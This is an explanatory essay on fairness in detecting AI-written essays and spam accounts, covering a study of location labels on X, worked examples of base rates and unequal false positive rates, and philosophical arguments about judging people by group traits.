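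Before the labels appeared, the mismatched accounts posted more scams, more about cryptocurrency and more misleading claims than the matched accounts, but they were less abusive and leaned no further left or right. The differences are real but small, and the largest, for cryptocurrency and scams, were about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen mismatched account would post more scam content than a randomly chosen matched one about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. X had suspended 3.0% of the mismatched accounts by the time the researchers checked, compared with 0.3% of the matched ones. A mismatch is therefore associated with a ninefold higher risk of suspension, but 97% of mismatched accounts were not suspended.

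Over the next 14 weeks, the mismatched accounts posted 13.1% less than they would have if they had followed the same trend as the matched ones. The fall was 29.2% for accounts that X placed in Africa and 24.4% for those in Asia. It was small or statistically undetectable for those in Europe, the Americas outside the US, and Oceania.

Chuai and colleagues interpret this difference as evidence of deliberate deception. They argue that an American is more likely to have moved to Canada or Europe than to Africa or Asia, so the accounts least likely to have an innocent explanation reacted most. If embarrassment at any mismatch caused the fall, they would expect a similar fall everywhere.

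The weak point is that a country label may hurt users more in some places than in others. An American who has moved to Lagos, or a Nigerian-American who spends half the year there, may expect more hostility over a "Nigeria" label than someone in Toronto expects over "Canada", and so might post less despite having nothing to hide.

The researchers' review of earlier work makes this plausible. When the Chinese platform Weibo began to display users' locations, replies that insulted people for their region became more common, although experiments on three other Chinese platforms found less bullying. On X, replies that pointed out a mismatch increased after the labels appeared but remained rare. Treating relocation to Africa or Asia as less plausible makes the same mismatch count as more suspicious for some countries than for others. The assumption may be right on average, but it leaves out Americans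 with family there.

Other results support the researchers' reading. Accounts that had posted more about cryptocurrency before the change cut their activity by 25.7%, compared with 13% for the rest, which is what one would expect of people who had been using a false location to sell something. Each explanation may be true of some accounts, but the data can't be used to tell which, because nobody knows where the account holders lived or what they intended.

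Even on the researchers' reading, about half of the mismatched accounts were in regions where posting barely changed, so many of them may have had ordinary reasons for the mismatch. The sample also includes 41 people who counted as mismatched only because they said they were in the US and X labeled their location as Puerto Rico or the US Virgin Islands, which are US territories. Chuai and colleagues conclude that platforms should treat a mismatch as a contextual warning sign, never as grounds for a penalty, and should let people contest a label.

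In this study, the labels did not detectably change the average number of reposts and replies per post, perhaps because X shows the location only on the profile page, which few people open before reposting. TechyGeeksHome's *Country Filter for X* (2026), a free browser extension, uses the labels to automatically hide posts and replies from whichever countries or regions the user selects. A user who selects Nigeria hides honest Nigerians, as well as anyone X has wrongly placed there. A scammer in Lagos whose VPN is missing from X's list can still appear under an American label.

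## Thresholds, base rates and unequal error rates

A sign can be informative even when it is wrong about most people who show it. A contradictory country label on X may be an example. How often a detector's flag is wrong depends on its threshold, its error rates and the base rate in the group. When base rates and error rates differ between groups, a detector that gives equal results across groups on one reasonable measure will usually give unequal results on another.

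### One detector, two groups

Suppose a university runs a detector on 1,000 essays by native writers and 1,000 by non-native writers, and a chatbot wrote 10% of each set. The detector catches 80% of the AI-written essays in both sets, but it wrongly flags 1% of the human-written essays by native writers and 5% of those by non-native writers. These rates are invented, but the gap in false flags lies between the very large one in the 2023 Stanford study and the very small one that Pangram reports.

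In each group, the detector flags 80 of the 100 AI-written essays. It also flags 9 of the 900 genuine essays by native writers and 45 of the 900 by non-native writers. About 10% of the flags on native writers are therefore wrong (9 of 89), compared with 36% of those on non-native writers (45 of 125).

Now suppose a chatbot wrote 30% of the non-native group's essays. The detector flags 240 of the 300 AI-written essays and 35 of the 700 genuine ones, so only 13% of the flags are wrong.

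| Group | AI-written | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of wrong flags | Honest writer's risk of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 10% | 80 | 9 | 10% | 1% |
| Non-native | 10% | 80 | 45 | 36% | 5% |
| Non-native | 30% | 240 | 35 | 13% | 5% |

The detector is the same in the last two rows. Its flags became more reliable only because more people in the group used a chatbot. An honest non-native writer is still five times as likely to be accused as an honest native writer.

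A teacher holding a flagged essay wants to know what share of flags are wrong, while an honest student worries about the false positive rate, the share of honest essays that get flagged. Fairness could therefore mean either that a flag is equally reliable whoever wrote the essay or that honest people run the same risk of being flagged whatever their group.

### Why the standards conflict

Researchers worked out the conflict between these standards during a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could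 be right, because an equally reliable rating must produce unequal errors when the groups' base rates differ. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended.

The algebra is short. Let p be a group's base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The detector correctly flags a fraction dp of all the group's essays and wrongly flags a fraction f(1 − p). If w is the share of wrong flags, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is

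w/(1 − w) = f(1 − p)/(dp),

which rearranges to

f = d × p/(1 − p) × w/(1 − w).

If two groups have the same d and w but different p, their f must differ. In the example, p/(1 − p) is 1/9 for native writers and 3/7 for a non-native group with 30% AI use. For flags to be equally reliable in both groups, with detection still at 80%, the detector would have to wrongly flag 3.9% of honest non-native writers. Then 27 of the 267 flags in the non-native group would be wrong, or 10%, the same as for native writers, but an honest non-native writer would be almost four times as likely to be flagged as an honest native writer. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) makes the general point that when base rates differ, equal detection rates and equally reliable flags are possible only with unequal false positive rates.

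If the detector instead wrongly flagged 1% of honest writers in both groups, 7 of the 247 flags on non-native writers (3%) would be wrong, compared with 10% of flags on native writers. A teacher would then have reason to trust a flag on a native speaker less than one on a non-native speaker.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions that scores should meet. The first is calibration within each group, so that, for example, 70% of essays with a score of 0.7 are AI-written. The second is that genuine essays have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that AI-written essays do too.

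The example shows why these conditions conflict. Let x be the average score of genuine essays and y the average score of AI-written essays, each the same in both groups. If the scores are accurate as probabilities, they must add up to the number of AI-written essays in each group. For the native group, with 10% AI use, that gives 900x + 100y = 100. For the non-native group, with 30% AI use, it gives 700x + 300y = 300. Dividing by 100 and by 300 gives 9x + y = 1 and 2.33x + y = 1. Both can hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, so the detector must always be right and certain. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and many other solutions would exist.

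The proof applies to scores from any source, including a teacher who estimates probabilities by eye. It also applies when the detector has no information about a writer's group, so deleting a nationality field doesn't avoid the conflict.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Near-perfect prediction is more feasible in text detection than in predicting crime, because the text has already been written when the detector runs, and the best detectors are nearly perfect on long, unedited texts. At the error rates Pangram reports, well under 1% of the flags would be wrong in either group of the example, and honest writers in both groups would have a very small risk of being flagged.

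Chouldechova also shows how to turn unequal error rates into unequal penalties. The difference between two groups' average penalties is the difference in their rates of being flagged, multiplied by the extra penalty for a flag. If every flag takes off ten marks, honest non-native writers in the example lose half a mark on average and honest native writers lose a tenth of a mark. This calculation does not use the base rate. Whether a higher base rate could ever justify the difference is an ethical question.

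### How much AI use differs by language background

Base rates do seem to differ, though the size of the gap depends on what counts as use. The largest estimate comes from Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. Without judging individual papers, they counted how many of 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers contained words that chatbots favour, then extended the 2018–2022 trend to estimate how many would have contained them without chatbots. If q is the observed share and h the expected one, chatbots must have influenced at least (q − h)/(1 − h) of the papers. For example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, against an expected 33%, which implies at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%. Counting papers that contain any of a large set of such words brings this minimum closer to the true figure.

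For papers published in 2025, the estimate was 37% for countries where most people speak English as a first language and 72% for all others. It was 85% for South Korea, 82% for China, 39% for the United States and 28% for the United Kingdom.

These figures count a paper if a chatbot changed the wording anywhere in its main text, even just to polish it, so longer texts are more likely to count. In December 2025 the estimate was 89% for full papers but 68% for abstracts. The 72% is therefore not the share of papers that a chatbot wrote, and it would be a poor base rate for a journal that lets authors use chatbots to polish their English.

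The gap between countries is also less certain than it looks from the two headline numbers. In the English-speaking countries, 92% of papers already contained at least one of the chosen words in 2022, which leaves little room to measure an increase. The standard error is 14 percentage points for Canada and 7 for the United Kingdom. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) points out that native speakers may also be better at removing a chatbot's odd phrasing, so their use of one may be harder to detect. Holzwarth and colleagues sorted papers by the country of the first author's institution, which does not show anyone's first language. France, at 33%, was below the United States, although its standard error is 11 points.

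Liang estimated AI use in preprints from the overall distribution of words. Having a chatbot proofread the texts raised the estimate by only about one percentage point. Estimated use in biology preprints was still higher in China and continental Europe than in North America and the United Kingdom. Light proofreading therefore can't explain the whole difference, though heavier rewriting might.

Isley and colleagues found that 69% of international applicants in 2025 used AI in their essays, against 39% of domestic ones, counting rewriting by a chatbot as use but not lighter help. These are shares of applicants, not of essays. In the two previous rounds, applicants who used AI submitted an average of 2.32 AI-written essays out of five. If that average held for both groups in 2025, a chatbot would have written roughly 32% of the international applicants' essays and 18% of the domestic ones. Language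 does not fully explain the gap, since the gap between applicants who submitted English test scores and those who did not was smaller.

Anyone who estimates base rates with a detector risks reasoning in a circle. In the example with 10% AI use in both groups, the detector flags 12.5% of the non-native group's essays and 8.9% of the native group's. A university that took flags as a measure of cheating would wrongly conclude that non-native writers cheat 40% more often. The correction is

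p = (share flagged − f)/(d − f),

which for non-native writers gives (12.5 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 10%. But it works only if the university already knows the error rates for each group. Isley and colleagues had genuine essays from before ChatGPT, on which GPTZero made very few errors, so wrong flags cannot account for a gap as large as theirs.

Whether a university lets students polish essays with a chatbot can matter more than any of these differences. Suppose that a chatbot wrote 100 of the 1,000 non-native essays and polished another 200 that students had written, and that students wrote the other 700 without help. Assume that the detector flags 38% of the polished essays, the rate Karr and colleagues measured for GPTZero on polished abstracts from 2013–15. It flags 80 AI-written essays, 76 polished ones and 35 unaided ones. If the university bans polishing, 35 of the 191 flags are wrong, or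 18%. If it allows polishing, 111 are wrong, or 58%, and the false positive rate for the group rises from 5% to 12%.

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after testing five detectors on reviews of scientific papers. The researchers counted "mixed" verdicts as human to give reviewers the benefit of the doubt, but the detectors still flagged as AI-written an unacceptably large share of the reviews that people had written and then polished with AI, as the rules allowed.

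### Raising the threshold for everyone

The simplest way to protect non-native writers is to raise the threshold until the detector wrongly flags only 1% of them. How many more AI-written essays the detector then misses depends on how the scores overlap. Suppose the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, and a chatbot's essays score the same whoever submits them. In this example, the higher threshold cuts the detection rate from 80% to 56% and the false positive rate for native writers from 1% to 0.13%.

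With the higher threshold, an honest non-native writer is much less likely to be flagged than before, but the risk is almost eight times that of an honest native writer, up from five times. Raising a threshold usually shrinks the difference between two false positive rates but increases their ratio, because the tail of the lower-scoring group's distribution thins out faster. A university that reported only the ratio would make an improvement look like a setback.

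The table compares this policy with three others when 10% of the essays in each group are AI-written. Together the groups have 1,800 genuine essays and 200 AI-written ones.

| Policy | False positive rate, native | False positive rate, non-native | Genuine essays flagged | AI-written essays missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 1% | 5% | 54 | 40 |
| Higher threshold for everyone | 0.13% | 1% | 10 | 87 |
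| Higher threshold for non-native writers only | 1% | 1% | 18 | 64 |
| No verdict between the two thresholds | 0.13% | 1% | 10 | 40, and 47 with no verdict |

The cost is much lower for a detector that separates the two kinds of text well, as Pangram did in Jabarian and Imas's audit.

A strict threshold also limits false positives only for the kind of writing the developer used to set it. Smirnov set a detector to wrongly flag 1% of human texts in one collection, but it then flagged 40% of formal essays by native speakers in another. He argues that fairness to formal writers conflicts with detecting unfamiliar chatbots.

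Some researchers think that no threshold can be good enough. Garland (2026) points out in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that a university doesn't know how each student writes, and that some students may write so much like a chatbot that any detector that catches the chatbot must flag them too. The argument measures the overlap between a student's writing and the chatbot's by total variation distance, which also underlies the limit on detectors that rely only on typicality. If the student closest to the chatbot is at a distance of 0.05, and the university allows a false positive rate of at most 1% for each student, the detector can catch at most 0.01 + 0.05, or 6%, of AI-written work.

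Garland also shows that if a fraction s of students write within a distance δ of the chatbot, a detector that catches a share t of AI-written work has an average false positive rate of at least s(t − δ). With s = 10%, δ = 0.05 and t = 80%, the bound is 7.5%, or 750 false accusations among 10,000 honest students who each submit one essay.

The mathematics is correct, but the result depends on how many students write that much like a chatbot. Garland says the numbers are illustrative and defends them as plausible partly by citing the Stanford study's 61% false positive rate. Newer measurements suggest the true share is far smaller. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.032% of learners' texts in its own tests. If it caught 80% of chatbot essays on the same topics, the same inequality implies that at most about one learner in 2,300 writes within 0.05 of the chatbot. The bound may matter more for short or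 formulaic tasks, such as summarising an article, where Garland expects human and machine answers to overlap more.

### A threshold for each group

A university could instead raise the threshold only for non-native writers. In the example, both groups then have a false positive rate of 1%, and the detector misses 64 AI-written essays instead of 87. But it catches 80% of the AI-written essays from native writers and 56% of those from non-native writers, so a non-native student who cheats is more than twice as likely to go undetected. The share of flags that are wrong still differs, at 10% for native writers and 14% for non-native writers.

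In *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection*, Jung, Fuertes-Panizo and colleagues (2025) developed FairOPT, a program that sets such thresholds automatically. It starts with the same threshold for every group, then adjusts each one in small steps to keep the detector accurate. It stops when accuracy is high enough in every group and the differences between groups are small enough. The researchers sorted texts into 60 groups by length, formality, positive or negative sentiment, and a personality type that another program inferred from the writing. They did not group texts by the writer's language or nationality.

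FairOPT reduced an average of five measures of disparity by about 27–33% across nine detectors, depending on the comparison. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 63.8% with a fixed threshold of 0.5 to 63.4%, but half of the texts were human-written, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The gap in false positive rates between the best-treated and worst-treated groups fell from 95 percentage points to 43, which is still far too large for the detectors to be used in a disciplinary case. Part of that gap may be noise, since the test set had fewer than 5,000 texts for 60 groups, or about 40 human-written texts in each.

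The grouping may also account for less of the improvement than the method's name suggests. In a version with 15 groups, FairOPT set every group's threshold between 0.97 and 0.998. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.98 for everyone might have achieved much of the same reduction, but the researchers do not report that comparison.

FairOPT shows that group thresholds do not always require personal data, because a program can compute length and formality from the text alone. But such thresholds help second-language writers only if those features capture what makes the detector flag them. A program could also infer a writer's first language from the essay and choose a threshold accordingly, but it would sometimes get the language wrong, and it would create the data on origin that the university wanted to avoid.

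Garland recommends that a university collect genuine work from each group, including first- and second-language speakers, measure the false positive rate for each group and type of assignment, and set separate thresholds instead of one for the whole institution. To apply a threshold by first language, the university must know the first language of every student whose essay it checks. Students who are bilingual, or who moved country as children, would be hard to classify. A student who plans to cheat also has a reason to claim a second-language background, because in the example this cuts the chance of being caught from 80% to 56%.

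A single higher threshold requires much less data. The university needs to know the language background only of the volunteers whose genuine essays it uses for testing. It can then choose the threshold that protects the worst-affected group and apply it to everyone, without asking other students where they come from. In the example, this threshold misses 23 more AI-written essays out of 200.

Even a separate threshold for non-native writers would not protect all of them equally, because learners with different first languages differ in how predictably they write. Setting thresholds for smaller groups would require more data about each student.

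### Withholding a verdict

A detector can also abstain, giving no verdict when the evidence is weak. In the example, the university could flag essays above the higher threshold, clear those below the lower one and treat the rest as undecided. It would flag only 10 genuine essays. About 91 essays would remain undecided, 47 AI-written and 44 genuine, so the score is nearly useless for telling these apart. Someone would have to look for other evidence or let them all pass.

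Abstention does not remove the disparity. Of the 44 genuine essays left undecided, 36 come from non-native writers and 8 from native writers. If an undecided result leads to an interview, honest non-native writers will attend more than four times as many interviews as honest native writers. An interview is much better than a penalty, but a student may still find it stressful and time-consuming.

Another approach is to abstain on whole categories of text. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) does this for short passages. Scores averaged over tokens vary more in short texts, so more human-written ones exceed a threshold set on long texts. If the average human score is the same at every length, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate at one length has a rate of about 5% at half that length and 12% at a quarter of it.

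A threshold set on longer passages can produce a very different false positive rate on short ones. Researchers tested Binoculars and two plain predictability scores on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, setting the thresholds on 200-token passages to aim for a 5% false positive rate. On 10-token passages, Binoculars wrongly flagged 29% of the human texts. The two plain scores flagged only 1–2%, because short human texts are less predictable to the model, but they also caught hardly any machine text.

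One remedy is to compare each passage with known human passages of the same length. If m such passages are available and k of them score at least as high as the new one, the program computes (k + 1)/(m + 1) and flags the passage if the result is 5% or less. For example, if three of 199 human passages score at least as high, the result is 4/200, or 2%, so the program flags the passage. On average over 300 random splits of the data, this method kept the false positive rate very close to 5% at every length.

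The program then abstains at any length where the detector catches too little machine text. When Janga and Zhan set the minimum at 80%, the program abstained on everything, because the best detection rate was 59%, for Binoculars at 200 tokens, the longest passages they tested. With a minimum of 50%, it gave verdicts only for Binoculars at that length. They estimate that one of the simpler scores would need about 1,100 tokens to reach 80%. Commercial detectors do better on passages as short as those tested, so these figures apply to the three open scores and not to detectors in general.

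This kind of abstention requires no information about the writer, but its guarantee holds only if the new text comes from the same population as the comparison texts. At 50 tokens, one score wrongly flagged about 5% of human texts overall, but 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news. Janga and Zhan did not test non-native writing, and they conclude that non-native writers need their own calibration and testing. A university would again have to decide whose essays to collect, though it could again ask volunteers.

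### Several detectors and repeated tests

A teacher who runs an essay through several detectors can raise or lower the risk of a false accusation, depending on how the results are combined. Suppose three detectors each have the error rates in the example and make their errors independently. If one flag is enough for an accusation, an honest native writer's chance of being accused rises from 1% to 3%, and an honest non-native writer's rises from 5% to 14%. If all three must flag the essay, the risk is negligible for both groups, but the detectors catch only 51% of AI-written essays.

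Real detectors' errors are correlated. The seven in the Stanford study agreed on far more of the TOEFL essays than they would have by chance, so requiring several detectors to agree may do very little to protect an honest learner.

The value of a second flag depends on whether the two detectors make the same mistakes. In the example with 10% AI use, the first flag on a non-native writer's essay is wrong 36% of the time. If a second, fully independent detector with the same error rates also flags the essay, the chance that it is genuine falls to about 3%. If the second detector repeats the first one's mistakes, the chance stays at 36%. A teacher who assumes the detectors are independent could therefore be far too confident in two matching flags.

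Detectors can also disagree so widely that the result of combining them depends on which ones are chosen. At the error rates Park and colleagues measured, a rule that accuses someone when any detector flags their text would accuse everyone if Log-rank were included. Requiring all the detectors to agree would lead to almost no accusations if Binoculars were among them.

A student's chance of being wrongly flagged also grows with each essay a university tests. If errors are independent, a native writer who submits 40 honest essays over a degree has a 33% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, and a non-native writer has an 87% chance. With five essays, the chances are 5% and 23%.

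This calculation seems realistic, judging by the admissions data. When Isley and colleagues counted Pangram's "mixed" label as a flag, 6% to 12% of the early applicants were wrongly flagged, depending on the year, compared with about 7% to 13% if errors had been independent. The errors were therefore spread over many people, not concentrated on a few with an unusual style.

When a detector's errors are concentrated on certain people, fewer people are affected, but the same honest student is flagged repeatedly. If a student's ordinary prose resembles a chatbot's, five flags in a year are almost no stronger as evidence than one, because the detector is reacting to the same habits each time. A disciplinary committee might reasonably see the five as much stronger evidence, and it can identify such a student only by comparing the flagged essays with work the student is known to have written alone.

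## Ethical and legal arguments about judging people by group traits

A detector that uses a trait to predict cheating or fraud will also flag honest people who share that trait. Philosophers disagree about when this wrongs those people, and the law differs between the United States, Britain and the European Union. Two invented cases help in comparing the arguments. Linh, a Vietnamese student, wrote an essay without help, but her university's detector flagged it. The detector makes more errors with second-language writers. An online marketplace blocked Tunde, a photographer in Lagos, from opening an account because spammers had opened 95% of the recent accounts created through his internet provider.

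### The case for generalising

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer defends generalisation, arguing that it can be useful without being true of most members of a group, so long as the trait is more common in that group than elsewhere. Pit bulls, one of his examples, made up only 1% of American dogs but caused a much larger share of the harm from bites, although most never hurt anyone. Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004) describes his model as the insurance industry, which sets drivers' premiums by group with little public complaint.

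Schauer also argues that nobody can avoid generalising. A teacher who believes Linh because she has a folder of notes is assuming that students with such notes usually write their own essays. This is still a generalisation, though a better one than a generalisation about Vietnamese students. Schauer accepts that people tend to give a visible trait such as race more weight than the statistics justify, and that this can be a reason to forbid its use even where it predicts something.

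Risse and Zeckhauser apply similar reasoning to the police in *Racial Profiling* (2004). They assume that members of some racial groups commit certain crimes more often, and that the police prevent more crime for the same disruption if they stop members of those groups at a higher rate. If there is a 60% chance that the culprit belongs to a group that makes up 25% of the population, a member of that group is 2.4 times (60/25) as likely to be guilty as a person picked at random.

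By the same calculation, if a chatbot wrote 30% of essays by non-native writers and 10% of those by native writers, a university with time to check only some essays would find three times as many AI-written ones per check in the non-native group. But Risse and Zeckhauser point out that checking only the likeliest group gives everyone else a "free crime". Native writers could use a chatbot without risk, and with 1,000 essays in each group, 100 of the 400 AI-written essays would go undetected. Risse and Zeckhauser therefore favour checking every group, at different rates.

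Risse and Zeckhauser's most disputed claim is about how much profiling harms innocent people. They argue that most of the resentment over profiling comes from racism elsewhere in society, and that police stops become a focal point for that racism. They think Black Americans would be only slightly better off if the police ended profiling and nothing else changed. They conclude that a utilitarian should count only the small extra harm that profiling adds. They concede that they cannot prove this.

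Annabelle Lever takes the opposite view in her reply, *What's Wrong with Racial Profiling?* She argues that existing racism is a reason to give each stop more weight, because it makes even minor harms harder to bear. This seems right in Linh's case, since a false accusation is worse for a student whose visa depends on her enrolment, even though the university did not write the visa rules.

Williams (2010), in *Risse and Zeckhauser on Racial Profiling*, argues against the reasoning by imagining a society in which platinum blondes have a higher rate of a serious sexually transmitted disease. Williams argues that doctors would still not be justified in profiling them, because being blonde has nothing to do with catching the disease. As a general rule this may forbid too much, since insurers also use traits that only correlate with accidents. But it does distinguish evidence that cheating produces,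 such as the predictable phrasing that comes from using a chatbot, from traits that have no causal link to cheating, such as speaking Vietnamese.

Risse and Zeckhauser's argument gives little support to either decision here, even if they are right about the police. They limit it to security, and to situations where investigators must decide quickly or screen many people. Elsewhere, they say, there is usually a strong case for gathering more information about the individual. A university has weeks to do so, and although the marketplace has only seconds at sign-up, it could let Tunde in and limit how many messages he sends in his first week. They also accept that profiling is pointless if other factors provide most of the predictive value, and what an account does may well predict spam better than its provider does.

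### Being treated as an individual

The most familiar objection is that judging someone by a group statistic violates their right to be treated as an individual. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen examined this claim in *We Are All Different* (2011). If treating someone as an individual meant using no generalisations, nobody could do it. He suggests a weaker reading, in which treating someone as an individual means judging them by all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics.

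On this reading, the university wrongs Linh if it relies on the score alone, because it could easily look at her earlier work and talk to her. Tunde's complaint is weaker, since the marketplace knows almost nothing else about him when he signs up. But the marketplace chose to collect so little, and if it also ignores his appeal, it is ignoring information he has volunteered.

Under the same reading, the right to be treated as an individual can require the use of group traits. Linh's first language is relevant because flags on second-language writers can be less reliable, as in the earlier example where 36% of them were wrong. A teacher who ignored her background in order to treat her as an individual would trust the flag too much.

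Other philosophers base the complaint on autonomy. People shape their own lives through their choices, and a judge who predicts their conduct only from what others have done gives those choices no weight. The argument fits Tunde's case well because the block depends entirely on what strangers did. The reply is that every prediction about a new customer has this problem, and a shop has to decide before the customer has done anything.

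### Demeaning treatment and unequal errors

Deborah Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that drawing distinctions between people is wrong when it demeans some of them, which means treating them as having lower moral worth from a position of some power over them. Whether an act demeans people depends on its meaning in a particular society, and it can demean them even if nobody intended an insult or felt one.

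A lecturer who announces that Linh's essay is too good for a Vietnamese student demeans her, but a detector's score on the essay probably does not. Tunde's case depends more on how the company acts. A notice that people from his country are unwelcome would be demeaning, while a silent spam score may not be. This is a weakness in the account, because the silent score does him the same practical damage and is harder to contest. Lippert-Rasmussen holds that discrimination, when it is wrong, is wrong mainly because of its harmful effects. On that view, Tunde has the same complaint in both versions.

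In *Faces of Inequality*, Sophia Moreau argues that discrimination can wrong people in three ways. It can subordinate them, deny them a basic good that they need to be equals in their society, or infringe their deliberative freedom, which is roughly the freedom to make choices without having to plan around other people's assumptions about them. Error rates don't measure this loss of freedom. If Linh starts to avoid certain words and add deliberate mistakes so that detectors will pass her writing, she has lost some of that freedom even if nobody ever flags her again.

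In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hellman examines competing standards for comparing error rates and separates what a judge should believe from what a judge should do. The reliability of a flag matters for belief, while the balance between wrong flags and missed cheats matters for action, because whoever sets the threshold decides how many honest people to accuse to catch one more cheat. If that balance differs between groups, that suggests, but does not prove, that the institution is giving one group's interests less weight.

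In the worked example, the detector wrongly flags 9 native writers and misses 20 AI-written essays submitted by native writers, a ratio of 0.45. For non-native writers it wrongly flags 45 and misses 20, a ratio of 2.25, which suggests serious unfairness. But if a chatbot wrote 30% of the non-native group's essays, the detector would wrongly flag 35 writers and miss 60 essays. The ratio would fall to 0.58, close to that of the native writers, although Linh's own risk of a false flag would be no lower. The ratio is therefore a useful warning about how an institution has set its threshold, but it can improve without reducing an honest student's risk.

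### Harm that falls on the same people

Risse and Zeckhauser describe Elmo Randolph, a Black dentist in New Jersey whom state troopers stopped more than fifty times between 1991 and 2000. Randolph said they never gave him a ticket. Each stop may have taken only minutes, which would barely change a total of the time lost by all drivers. The objection is that a burden that is tolerable once may be intolerable when the same person bears it repeatedly, and that a policy based on a fixed trait guarantees this repetition.

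Linh has this problem if her ordinary prose sets off the detector, because she will submit dozens of essays before she graduates. Tunde may have it too, for a different reason. Suppose ten companies each refuse 2% of honest customers. If their errors are independent, about 18% of customers will be refused at least once, and practically nobody will be refused by all ten. If all ten buy the same fraud score, they will refuse the same 2%. Kathleen Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision becomes a serious wrong when it spreads in this way and shuts someone out of a wide range of opportunities.

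One answer is to choose people for checking at random, which spreads the burden but is somewhat less efficient. If 10% of essays in one group and 30% in another of the same size are AI-written, a random check finds an AI-written essay 20% of the time, compared with 30% for a check aimed at the second group. A university can easily accept that loss. A marketplace facing millions of spam accounts may not be able to, but it can at least share its fraud scores less widely and correct mistakes quickly.

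### Being disbelieved

Linh tells her lecturer that she wrote the essay, and the lecturer does not believe her. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. This wrongs the speaker as someone who knows things and can tell others about them, in addition to any penalty that follows. Fricker's best-known example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whose truthful testimony a white jury is too prejudiced to believe.

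Linh suffers this injustice if the lecturer disbelieves her because of an assumption about Asian students. If the lecturer trusts the software too much and would have dismissed anyone, the lecturer has still made a mistake, but it does not meet Fricker's definition. Fricker allows for innocent errors, such as mistaking a shy person's averted eyes for insincerity.

A lecturer could also reasonably doubt Linh's denial. If all honest students and 90% of cheats deny cheating, her denial raises the chance that she is innocent only from 36% to 38%. But if she can explain why she chose her argument or what she cut, that is stronger evidence, because a cheat would find it harder to fake. A lecturer who refuses to listen to her explanation because of her accent commits the wrong that Fricker describes.

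Nobody asks Tunde for his side, so nobody disbelieves him. Fricker also describes pre-emptive testimonial injustice, in which prejudice keeps people from being consulted at all. A spam filter has no prejudices, so the term fits only if the company's staff decided that people like Tunde were not worth hearing.

### Why 95% may not justify blame

Suppose 95 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard while five stand aside. A camera records the numbers but no faces. Any prisoner picked at random is 95% likely to be guilty, yet most people think a court should not convict that prisoner on that basis. A court might convict on the word of an eyewitness who is right less than 95% of the time. Philosophers have tried to explain what the eyewitness adds if it isn't a higher probability.

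Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), argues that evidence must have a suitable causal connection to what the accused did. The attack caused the eyewitness to see this prisoner's face, but the count of attackers would be 95 whichever prisoners stood aside. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher, in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), start from the related idea that evidence should be sensitive, meaning that it would probably have been different had the accused been innocent. They argue that sensitivity matters because of incentives. If a court convicts every prisoner who was in the yard, nobody there has a legal reason to stand aside. Lara Buchak, in *Belief, Credence, and Norms* (2014), thinks that blaming a person requires believing that they did it, and that a high probability alone is not enough for that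 belief.

The block on Tunde fails all of these tests. His internet provider would be the same whether he sold photographs or sent spam, and behaving honestly did not help him. The company could fairly defend a temporary limit on a new account as a way to protect its customers, not to blame him. It need not believe anything about Tunde to do that, just as an insurer need not believe that a young driver will crash. But that defence does not justify a public label that calls him a spammer.

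Linh's case is less clear. A detector's score depends on the text she submitted, and most honest essays get a low score, so it is more like an eyewitness than like the count of prisoners. But the reliability of a flag also depends on how many of the group's essays a chatbot wrote. If the detector catches 80% of AI-written essays and has a 1% false positive rate for native writers, a flag is 95% reliable once a chatbot has written about 19% of their essays. At the 5% false positive rate for non-native writers, a chatbot would have to write about 54%. Much of the apparent certainty about Linh would then come from what her classmates did. And if her normal style always triggers the detector, the flag is not sensitive to whether she cheated, because an honest essay by her would also be flagged.

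If eyewitnesses are wrong more often than a 95% statistic, a system that accepts eyewitness testimony but rejects the statistic will punish more innocent people. This is a serious objection to rejecting statistical evidence. It has force when a wrong decision does the same harm in both cases and nobody can find out more, but in a disciplinary hearing somebody usually can find out more.

### Is phrasing as objectionable as a nationality field?

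The practical harm to Linh is the same whether the program uses nationality directly or responds to phrasing common among Vietnamese speakers, so the objections about repeated harm and unequal errors apply in both cases. The objection about demeaning treatment applies mainly to the direct use of nationality, because whoever adds points for a Vietnamese passport has decided that being Vietnamese counts against a person.

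There is also more reason to treat phrasing as evidence than a passport. Phrasing is part of the essay, and if a chatbot had written the essay, the chatbot's habits would show in it. A passport is not a trace of anything Linh did. Some correlates, such as a phone prefix or Tunde's provider, are more like the passport because they describe the person rather than the suspected act.

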